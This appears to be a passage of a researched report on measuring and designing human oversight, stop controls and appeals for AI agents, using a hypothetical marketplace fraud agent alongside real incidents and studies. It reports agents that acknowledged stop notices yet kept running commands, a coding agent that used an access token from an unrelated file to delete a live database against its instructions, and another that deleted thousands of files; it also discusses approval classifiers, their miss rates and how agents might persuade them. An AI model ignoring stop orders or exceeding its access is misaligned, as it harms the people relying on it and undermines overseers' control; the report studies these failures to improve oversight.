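An agent's decision may also vary from run to run. The marketplace could rerun the seller's case 100 times in a simulation and count how often the agent suspends her. This would reveal suspensions that depended on chance. It differs from the test that Freiesleben and colleagues define, which varies the choices made in building a predictive model.

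The other two tests use the seller's own information. For incorrect data, Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which would let her change 400 orders to 40 and see whether the decision changes. For neglected evidence, she must be able to submit the blog post. A conventional classifier has no input for a blog post, so a person must judge how much it matters. A language model could read the post and reconsider, but the same agent might repeat its original mistake.

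Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that these measures could be expensive and expose trade secrets. They reply that a decision maker who cannot support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. They offer definitions, proofs and small illustrations, but have not tested whether people win more appeals with this evidence.

### What does NIST ask organisations to measure?

NIST, the US standards agency, covers appeals in Measure 3.3 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The measure calls for processes that let end users and affected communities "report problems and appeal system outcomes", and for organisations to include the results in their evaluation metrics. NIST's accompanying playbook suggests actions that correspond to parts of the correction yield:

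| NIST's suggestion | Related measure |
|---|---|
| Measure awareness of the feedback process | Reach of notice |
| Measure participation in it | Filing rate |
| Analyse the type and rate of appeals and their results | Filing rate and overturn rate |
| Measure how well error reporting works | Parts of every stage |

In the playbook, NIST does not define formulas or set targets, nor does it ask organisations to estimate how many errors went unreported or to check that a successful appeal led to a remedy. Its suggestion about appeals mentions only end users, so an organisation that followed it literally would leave out the seller's customers. Under Measure 4.2, NIST separately suggests measuring how often overrides happen. NIST says it is revising the framework and will then update the playbook.

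### Ways to gather the data

No single method can supply all these measures:

| Method | What testers do | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document audit | Read policies, code and technical documents | Which controls and appeal routes the deployer describes | Whether they work |
| Stop drill | Order a stop while the agent is working | Stop success, latency and effects after the halt | Whether anyone would notice a real problem |
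| Seeded errors | Put cases with known mistakes in front of reviewers | How many mistakes reviewers catch | Mistakes unlike the planted ones |
| Test complaints | File challenges through the public route | Access, delay, review and remedy | How many wronged people would file |
| Blind second review | Have new reviewers judge a random sample without seeing the first decision | How many errors exist, including uncontested ones | Facts that no reviewer has |
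| Production logs | Analyse records of real actions | Volumes, times and rare events | Whether an action was right, and anything the system did not record |

#### Document audits

Documents are easy to study, but they describe intentions better than results. Shi and DiFranzo observe that a reader can know an agent called an outside service without knowing who authorised the call or whether anyone independently checked the result. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports security problems that a scanner found in the code of six open-source agent projects. It treats the findings as a lower bound and does not claim to measure end-to-end auditability from public material alone.

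Questionnaires have a similar weakness. In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) compiled 245 questions for assessing AI risks. They reviewed 16 existing frameworks and knew of none that covered all eight of Australia's AI ethics principles, which include contestability. Most of their questions have yes-or-no answers, and they warn that this can encourage a "checkbox mentality" unless assessors also ask for evidence. For example, an assessor could ask for records showing how long the last 50 appeals took, as well as whether an appeals process exists.

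#### Stop drills

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) shows how to design a stop drill. Agents logged in to a server and ran several commands to check its health. After the first or second command, Munirathinam sent a notice telling the agent to stop, either in the output of a command or as a message in the conversation. Other runs had no notice, to confirm that the agents normally finished the task.

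Munirathinam counted an agent as having stopped only if it issued no more commands, and separately recorded whether it acknowledged the notice:

| Model | Where the notice appeared | Acknowledged | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

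The two OpenAI models ran about 2.5 more commands on average after the notice to stop. When the notice appeared in the conversation, they finished the job and then mentioned that someone had asked them to stop. If a drill counted an acknowledgement as success, all of those runs would have passed.

In a second test with six models, Munirathinam compared asking the agent to stop with having the surrounding software end its run. Agents that were only asked to stop did so in 28 of 120 trials (23 per cent) and took 195 further actions in total. The software stopped the agent in all 120 trials and caused no false stops in 60 runs without a notice.

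These results are weak evidence of how current models respond to a request, because most of the models are old. The software's perfect score shows only that the program worked, since Munirathinam designed it to end the run as soon as it detected the notice. The simulated task did not test whether queued jobs or work outside the run would continue, which is where the marketplace's stop might fail.

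The method is still useful, though scoring by keyword can produce false positives. An early version of the scoring program searched for the word "recuse" to detect an acknowledgement, but the test account's name contained that word. Runs without a notice exposed the mistake, because the program recorded an acknowledgement in one of them.

A small number of drills cannot rule out rare failures. If a stop works in all of *n* independent tests, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. After 60 drills without a failure, this upper limit is about 5 per cent. To show that fewer than 1 stop in 1,000 fails, a deployer would need about 3,000 drills without a failure, in conditions that resemble real use.

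Drills should also include the employees who would have to give the order to stop the agent. If nobody stops it, testers can use a distinction from Gaube and colleagues to check whether the employee lacked the permission, skill or willingness to act, or had no suitable intervention available. Training might solve the first problem, but the second needs a different control.

#### Test complaints and second reviews

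Under the State of Oregon's *Attachment E User Feedback* (2026), part of its policy on responsible AI use, the owner of an AI system should be able to say, before continuing to use it, that if someone flags a problem, "a human will actually see it", and that repeated problems will lead to changes in the system. A tester can check the first part by sending a complaint and the second by sending several about the same fault.

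For the marketplace, testers could create seller accounts, have the agent suspend them, and file appeals with known correct outcomes. Some appeals should come from people who cannot log in, write poor English or learned of the suspension late. Others should come from simulated fraudsters, to measure wrongful reversals. Testers should follow each successful appeal until the account and its orders are restored.

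A blind second review is the best way to find errors that nobody contested. Suppose new reviewers examine a random 200 of the agent's 3,000 suspensions and judge 20 wrongful. The estimated error rate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 15 per cent, or about 200 to 450 wrongly suspended sellers. If the marketplace corrected 20 of these wrongful suspensions, its yield was between about 4 and 10 per cent.

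The new reviewers will make mistakes too. If they misjudge 5 per cent of cases in each direction, then among 300 wrongful and 2,700 correct suspensions, they would label 285 + 135 = 420 as wrongful. Seeded cases can reveal how often reviewers make each kind of mistake, and the tester can then adjust the estimate:

true error rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

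Here, the observed rate is 14 per cent, the false alarm rate is 5 per cent and the detection rate is 95 per cent. The formula gives (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.10, which is the true rate. The adjustment works only if the seeded cases are about as difficult as the real ones.

### What the numbers can hide

A low override rate can mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes or that nobody reads the approval prompts. Consider two invented deployments in which reviewers never block a harmless action:

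| | Accurate agent, careful reviewers | Poor agent, unread prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions sent for approval | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful actions | 110 | 1,000 |
| Harmful actions blocked | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful actions that went through | 10 | 900 |

The production logs would show the same override rate for both groups of reviewers. Seeded errors would tell them apart, because the first group catches about 91 per cent of harmful actions and the second only 10 per cent.

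More prompts can also make oversight worse by causing approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a fresh reviewer who sees only five requests with a tired one who has seen hundreds. Suppose a deployer asks for approval of only the riskiest actions, which include 60 per cent of the harmful ones, and a fresh reviewer catches 90 per cent of those. That blocks 54 per cent of all harmful actions. If the deployer asks about every action instead, a tired reviewer might catch only 20 per cent of the harmful ones. The deployer's oversight would still look better after this change if it reported only its blockable share.

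*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests detecting fatigue by tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often over time. Less disagreement could also mean that the agent has improved, so the marketplace should compare how many seeded errors its employees catch at the start and end of a shift. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that oversight can be overloaded without anyone noticing, long before it lets a visible failure through. A year without incidents is therefore poor evidence that anyone is reading the prompts.

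Averages can hide rare but severe actions. If an agent makes 990 edits to internal notes and permanently deletes 10 accounts, and staff can restore only the notes, 99 per cent of its actions are reversible. Averages can also hide groups that rarely file appeals. Suppose that 150 of the 240 wrongly suspended sellers who received notice write fluent English. If 34 of them appeal and only 2 of the other 90 do, the overall filing rate is 15 per cent, but it is 23 per cent among fluent writers and 2 per cent among the rest. Deployers should break down their figures by severity and by group, although small groups may need several months of data.

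Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation called READY in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. Reaching a reliability target of 76 per cent required people to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases.

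Once a number affects a deployer's reputation or legal position, the deployer has a reason to improve the number without improving the service. It could:

- count notices as delivered when it sends them;
- run drills when the agent has no queued work;
- close difficult appeals quickly to shorten the average decision time;
- label a $5 voucher an effective remedy;
- classify fewer suspensions as wrongful, which shrinks the denominator of the correction yield.

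Outsiders can make this harder by choosing the samples, running unannounced drills and setting the definitions in advance. It also helps to publish counts alongside percentages. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that the people who oversee an agent should not benefit from approving its output, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

### Should there be one overall score?

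A single score would let a buyer or regulator compare deployments easily. Moreira and colleagues propose one for contestability, the Contestability Assessment Score. An assessor rates eight properties, divides each rating by its maximum and adds up the results using fixed weights:

CAS = Σ λₚ × (*s*ₚ / maximum of *s*ₚ)

Here, *s*ₚ is the rating for property *p* and λₚ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Moreira and colleagues apply it to an AI system that helps hospital radiologists read chest X-rays:

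| Property | Weight | Rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
| Explanation quality | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |
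| Total | 1.00 | – | 0.551 |

Patients have no formal appeal process in this example, and only clinicians can start a challenge, yet the system scores 0.551. A deployment that nobody could contest could score even higher, because full marks for explainability, traceability, auditing and explanation quality add up to 0.59.

Adding the ratings together lets good explanations make up for a missing appeal route, even though an affected person needs both. Changing the weights would not solve this. With equal weights, the radiology system would score 0.54, almost the same as before.

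Moreira and colleagues also give a more abstract formula that includes the success rate of the worst-served group. In the radiology example, that group would be patients, with a success rate of zero. This measure is better than the average because it draws attention to the people the system fails, but the Contestability Assessment Score does not include it. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective.

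Correction yield is also a single number, but it is easier to defend because it has no arbitrary weights and measures the share of wronged people who got a remedy. Its stages happen in sequence, so a zero at any stage makes the whole product zero. However, it does not measure stops or wrongful reversals, and there is no obvious way to combine it with stop latency, since that would require deciding how many seconds of delay are worth one reinstated seller.

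Separate measures are therefore better than one overall score. Buyers and regulators who need a simple answer could set a minimum for each measure and require a deployment to meet them all. For the fraud agent, they might require that 99 per cent of stops take effect within 5 seconds, that notice reaches 95 per cent of affected sellers and customers, and that at least half of wrongful suspensions end in an effective remedy within three days. A marketplace with a perfect stop button but a correction yield of 6.7 per cent would then fail. These thresholds are only illustrations, and stricter ones would suit actions that are harder to undo.

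## What happens as agents act faster and with less supervision?

A stop that takes effect within five seconds sounds fast, but an agent can do a lot in five seconds. How much harm a stop prevents depends on how quickly the agent acts and how long people take to respond:

effects before the halt = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose the fraud agent cancels two orders a second. An employee takes 20 seconds to notice and 10 to decide, and the system takes another 5 to stop. By then the agent has cancelled 70 orders, and an instant stop button would have saved only 10 of them.

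In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The evidence is thin because TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* relies on a Reddit post no longer online. The agent was rebuilding a testing environment, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. It mistook junctions, which are links to folders stored elsewhere, for ordinary folders and followed them into the developer's live files. The incident also damaged the project's Git repository, and the developer could not recover the file history.

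If the agent deleted files at a steady rate of about 468 a second, the result of a stop would have been:

| Total response time | Files already deleted | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 468 | 1% |
| 10 seconds | 4,681 | 10% |
| 30 seconds | 14,044 | 29% |
| 60 seconds | 28,088 | 58% |
| 103 seconds or more | 48,218 | 100% |

A rate limit has to count effects rather than tool calls. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, from the French site Developpez.com, a clean-up script that the agent had written did the deleting. A limit on tool calls per minute might therefore have counted one command and allowed it. A limit that paused any script after 500 deletions would have paused this one in just over a second.

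Slow agents can also do a lot of harm if nobody notices for days, even if the stop itself is instant.

Holding each action for a time *h* before it becomes final changes the result:

final effects = action rate × max(0, response time − *h*)

If the script had moved the files to a recycle bin that emptied after a day, the developer could have responded hours later and lost nothing.

### The PocketOS database

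PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent, running in the programming tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a login credential failed. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single deletion request, which took nine seconds.

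A single action caused the harm, so a faster stop button would not have helped. PocketOS needed a check before the request or a delay after it. Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours when customers made them on its website, but not when programs made them through its API. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but it ran one anyway.

Accounts of how much data PocketOS recovered differ mainly because they were written at different times. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible, and that PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's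 *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says that the customer has all its data again. PocketOS probably lost its database for a weekend but not permanently.

The incident still caused damage that weekend. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails. These firms and drivers had not chosen the agent, and most had probably never heard of Railway.

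Most of the delay was spent waiting for somebody with the knowledge and authority to act. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. Once the chief executive responded, Railway restored the data from separate disaster backups in about an hour, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*.

Another Railway customer had less luck. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, described deleting the wrong volume through the same API and asked for any available backup. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. Railway has since said that it keeps disaster backups whether or not customers set up their own, so it is unclear why the two customers got different answers, though publicity may have helped PocketOS.

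A later customer asked for the same kind of recovery in docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A command inside the database had erased this customer's data but left the storage volume intact. According to the accepted reply, Railway could restore a deleted volume but could not reverse such a command. Deployers should test recovery for each way of losing data, because one successful recovery is little evidence that recovery will work in other cases.

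Railway now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours too. If the same deletion happened again, PocketOS would have two days to undo it.

### Speed, autonomy, numbers and chains

Faster agents and more autonomous agents need different controls. A fast agent that asks for approval before each cancellation does no harm while it waits for an answer. If the deployer removes the approval prompts, an employee has to notice the problem some other way, so detection takes longer. Perez found that people stopped agentic systems more often than other AI systems, but most of those incidents involved physical harm, which is usually easier to notice than a wrong entry in a database.

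Adding agents can overwhelm a control that works well for one. Suppose each agent raises six alerts an hour and an employee needs two minutes to deal with each alert, so one employee can supervise five agents. With 20 agents, 120 alerts arrive every hour and the employee handles 30. After four hours the backlog is 360 alerts and a new alert waits 12 hours, even though no single agent has become faster or more autonomous.

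Chains of dependent actions cause a different problem, because later steps build on earlier mistakes. If each step in a 50-step task has a 1 per cent chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one is about 39 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), assuming the errors are independent. In the seller's case, every harmful action followed from one wrong finding of fraud. Trying to repair a mistake can lengthen the chain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, an agent trying to undo an error mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

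These differences affect which controls a deployer should choose. Rate limits and delays help with speed, and sampling or alarms help with autonomy. More agents require more reviewers or fewer alerts. For long chains, the most useful control is a check at the step that everything else depends on. In the seller's case, that step is the finding of fraud.

### How much autonomy do people give agents?

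*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) has the most detailed data on how people supervise agents. It draws on Claude Code sessions and on 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API. A "turn" lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

| Measure | Newer users or simple tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
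| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 87% | 67% |

The first two rows compare users of Claude Code, and the third compares tasks on the API. Experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted more often. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from checking each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. It therefore argues that rules should not require a person to approve every action.

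That reading is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more corrections. Many interruptions had little to do with safety. In about 32 per cent of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching an agent works only if there is time to intervene, and there was none in the PocketOS case.

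The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Less supervision may therefore be a reasonable response to better work.

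Only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. The share is far below the 21.5 per cent of tools that Waghmare and Sufi classed as irreversible, partly because agents spend most of their time reading and editing. It can be much higher in a particular task. The fraud agent sent 40 emails to customers, and Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

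The study has several limits:

- It covers one company's models, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the API calls.
- Claude classified the calls, and manual checks found that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The 87 and 67 per cent figures are therefore upper limits.
- Anthropic could not connect separate API calls into whole tasks, see reviews that took place in customers' own systems, or always tell real actions from simulated ones.
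- The data describe what users do. They do not show whether affected parties could object.

Newer figures suggest that supervision of individual actions has continued to decline. *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, an article on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), reports data that Anthropic released in August 2026. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. About 62 per cent of users had at some point either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

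### Approval fatigue

When Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode* in March 2026, users were accepting 93 per cent of permission prompts. *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the figure had reached 97 per cent by August. Most of those requests may have been harmless. By contrast, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that people engage more with one meaningful choice than with a long series of small ones, although they may reject a plan for its quality rather than its risk.

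Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to complete coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run the command. The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

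The testers weren't working on their own files, so they had less to lose and may have been less careful than ordinary users. That would affect the overall rate more than the decline during the session, and approval fatigue predicts the decline.

### Software that approves actions

Developers have responded by giving the approval step to another AI system. Anthropic's version, called auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Users can switch back to manual approval.

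Auto mode allows an agent to read files and edit those inside the project without review. Riskier actions, such as shell commands and access to outside services, go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow them. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking. A second stage reasons more carefully about any action the first stage flags, and can allow it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system asks a person, or ends the run if nobody is available.

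In March, Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. There were only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some code does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems.

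However, careful review may be rare. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same planted commands that the testers were given. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Harmful actions that the user had not clearly asked for, and that were at least as bad as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

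*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a similar system at Cursor. Its classifier can open files to see what a command would do, and it blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews. The system is convenient because it interrupts the user in only about 7 per cent of conversations. Gomes and McPeak tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from internal use and on artificial dangerous cases, but they do not publish the share of dangerous actions it misses, so their results don't show how safe the system is.

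The mistakes a classifier can catch depend partly on the information it receives. Anthropic's default rules block an agent that searches for other credentials, which is close to what the PocketOS agent did. The 48,218 files would probably have been harder to save. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of earlier commands, so it might not have detected that some folders were links to live files.

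Both classifiers judge whether an action fits what the user wants. The marketplace's fraud team wants the agent to suspend fraudsters, so such a classifier would probably approve the seller's suspension. Automated approval can make override more reliable for users and deployers, but it gives affected parties no new way to object.

### Lessons from securities trading

Stock markets have the longest experience with software that acts too fast for people to follow. On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital was using new trading code that its staff had installed on only seven of eight servers. The new orders activated a disused function on the eighth. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 settlement order, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The company lost more than $460 million,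 or roughly $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to automatic controls on the firm's total exposure. The account built up positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit could have stopped the trading almost at once.

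Regulators and exchanges now use several controls that act at different times. The last column suggests equivalents for the marketplace:

| Control | Rule in securities trading | Possible rule for the fraud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limit before the action | The US Market Access Rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear erroneous | Refuse to cancel more than 20 orders an hour for one seller |
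| Limit on repetition | EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms to disable an algorithm after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee restarts it | Pause after 50 suspensions until an employee has checked a sample |
| Kill function | The same regulation requires firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately | Delete every queued cancellation and email |
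| Trading halt | US exchanges pause a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds | Hold all new suspensions if the daily number triples |
| Cancelling erroneous trades | Exchanges can cancel trades at prices far from a reference price, usually if someone asks within 30 minutes | Reverse every action in a batch that relied on faulty data |

Even a short halt can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. During a market halt, many traders can reconsider their orders, but if the fraud agent pauses, the marketplace has to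 make sure someone is looking at its cases.

Requiring controls does not guarantee that they work. The Market Access Rule was already in force when Knight's system failed, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty for violating the rule. The marketplace would need to test its limits by simulating realistic faults, including failures of the limits themselves.

Trading also shows why quick reversal needs a clear rule. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those just before the crash. If an investor had sold at 59 per cent below the earlier price, the trade stood. In Knight's case, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, so the company bore most of its losses. A strict threshold is arbitrary for trades close to it, but it lets people on the other side of a trade know quickly whether the trade will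 stand. The seller's customers also benefit from knowing quickly what they can rely on, since some will buy elsewhere as soon as they read that their order is cancelled.

The comparison is limited because a share's public price helps to identify obvious errors, but no similar number shows whether a seller is honest. Trading controls also protect markets and firms more than they give individuals a hearing, so the marketplace could adopt all five and still need an appeals desk.

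### How AI can help people supervise and appeal

More capable agents could also make control easier by asking before they act. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and about 11 per cent of its pauses were to get approval or confirmation. Asking helps only if the agent recognises that it should ask, and the PocketOS agent did not.

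Agents can also leave better records than people. PocketOS and Railway could both reproduce the exact request that deleted the database, including the volume's identifier, while an employee who makes a hurried phone call may leave no record. But an agent's later explanation is much weaker evidence than its log. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had acted, it wrote a confession listing the rules it had broken. A language model can produce a convincing account of its reasons whether or not it is accurate, so a reviewer should start with the logged actions.

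An AI system could help the person affected by translating a notice, finding the deadline, identifying missing evidence and drafting an appeal. That could raise the filing rate, which limited the correction yield more than any other stage in the earlier example. It would also help fraudsters write persuasive appeals, so the marketplace would receive more appeals, both honest and fraudulent. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, honest sellers might wait longer.

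Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could also reduce the burden of examining government decisions. US officials took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble to change a single number in an air-quality standard. AI tools could help courts, lawmakers and the public question records of that size and find the assumptions that matter. Caputo proposes that agencies document the purpose, testing and version of each AI system they use, and that some model updates count as changes to the rule itself and require a new public process.

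Caputo makes a legal argument and does not report a trial of AI-assisted review. He says the basic tools already exist but would need testing in each field. The marketplace could still apply his proposal after the seller wins her appeal, by having an AI system search the agent's other 2,999 suspensions for sudden jumps in orders with an innocent explanation. Human reviewers might take weeks to do that, and the honest sellers who never appealed would benefit most.

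*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes moving some legal checks to the moment of action, because courts rule slowly and after the event. For example, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks that included the intrusion at Hugging Face in July. Under the proposal, software would check each action against machine-readable legal terms before allowing it. This could work for a clear rule, such as a required notice period, but it would work less well for deciding whether a seller is honest. The paper lists testing the proposal in practice among its open questions.

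### Does an AI reviewer count as independent?

An AI reviewer may repeat the mistakes it is supposed to find. Suppose the fraud agent decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, and an AI reviewer with the same 90 per cent accuracy checks them all. If their mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer will miss about 10 of the agent's errors. If 60 of the reviewer's mistakes fall on cases the agent also got wrong, it will miss 60 of the agent's errors. The reviewer's overall accuracy is 90 per cent either way, so a tester has to measure how it performs on the cases the agent got wrong.

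Human reviewers can share blind spots with software as well. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands gives these results:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5 per cent of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Some commands were probably harder to recognise as dangerous. Combining the testers' decisions with auto mode's would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0 to only 89.6 per cent, though more attentive people would presumably have added more.

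Using a different model for the review may help, but the reviewer also needs different information. If neither system has seen the blog post, both may conclude that the seller is a fraudster. Hiding the first system's reasoning can help too. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from its classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. In tests, the classifier did worse when it could see those messages and the results of the agent's commands. An appeal reviewer, whether human or AI, could look at the evidence and the seller's objection before reading the agent's conclusion.

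Even an AI reviewer with completely unrelated errors would not be legally independent if the marketplace chose it, wrote its instructions and could replace it after too many reversals. The Digital Services Act also prevents platforms from using only automated means to decide the complaints it covers. A reasonable compromise is to let AI sort appeals, gather evidence and recommend quick reinstatement in clear cases, while staff supervise the results. A person would have to examine the evidence before rejecting any appeal. The marketplace would then need to monitor its wrongful reversal rate, because fraudsters would soon learn which appeals the AI recommends accepting.

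## What do legal procedure and technical rollback each secure, and how can they be combined?

Legal procedure and technical rollback can both reopen the seller's account. An engineer can restore the account's earlier status without deciding whether the suspension was wrong, while a reviewer who upholds her appeal has decided that it was.

| | Legal procedure | Technical rollback |
|---|---|---|
| What it settles | Whether the action was justified and who deserves a remedy | What state a system is in |
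| Who usually starts it | The affected party | The deployer or user |
| Time it takes | Days to years | Often seconds to hours |
| What it needs | Notice, a forum and evidence | A saved state or a compensating action, and access to the system |
| How far it reaches | People and companies that the law can bind | Systems that the deployer can change |

Rollback usually serves the deployer, which controls the systems and chooses what to restore. Railway recovered the PocketOS database too late to help the drivers who had already arrived and found no record of their bookings. Legal procedure starts with a complaint from the affected party, so it usually doesn't help people who never complain.

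### Where each fails alone

Suppose the marketplace discovers a faulty data feed and rolls back everything the fraud agent did overnight. The seller's account reopens by morning, exactly as it was. But the real fraudsters' accounts reopen too, and nobody has established that she is honest. The agent could suspend her again the next night over the same jump in orders. She also has no finding to show her customers or use to claim compensation.

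Banks sometimes restore money in the same way. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments from consumer accounts, lets a bank skip the investigation if it corrects the error the customer alleges, according to *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025). Skipping the investigation makes sense for a disputed $20 payment, but nobody finds out whether a thief, a merchant or the customer was responsible.

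A successful appeal can come too late to help. In his dissent in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Justice William Brennan pointed out that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, his family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and back payments would not return the house. A seller who wins an appeal after two months may have no business left to reopen.

### How the law reverses what software cannot

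Software can change only the systems it has access to, but a legal rule can take money back from another company, cancel a contract or require an organisation to correct what it told other people.

#### Payments

In the earlier example, an abrupt stop left 15 customers with neither their goods nor their money. Those who paid by credit card could dispute the charge under Regulation Z, the US rule on consumer credit, because the goods never arrived. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, confirms that they do not have to contact the merchant first, so they can get their money back even if the marketplace ignores them.

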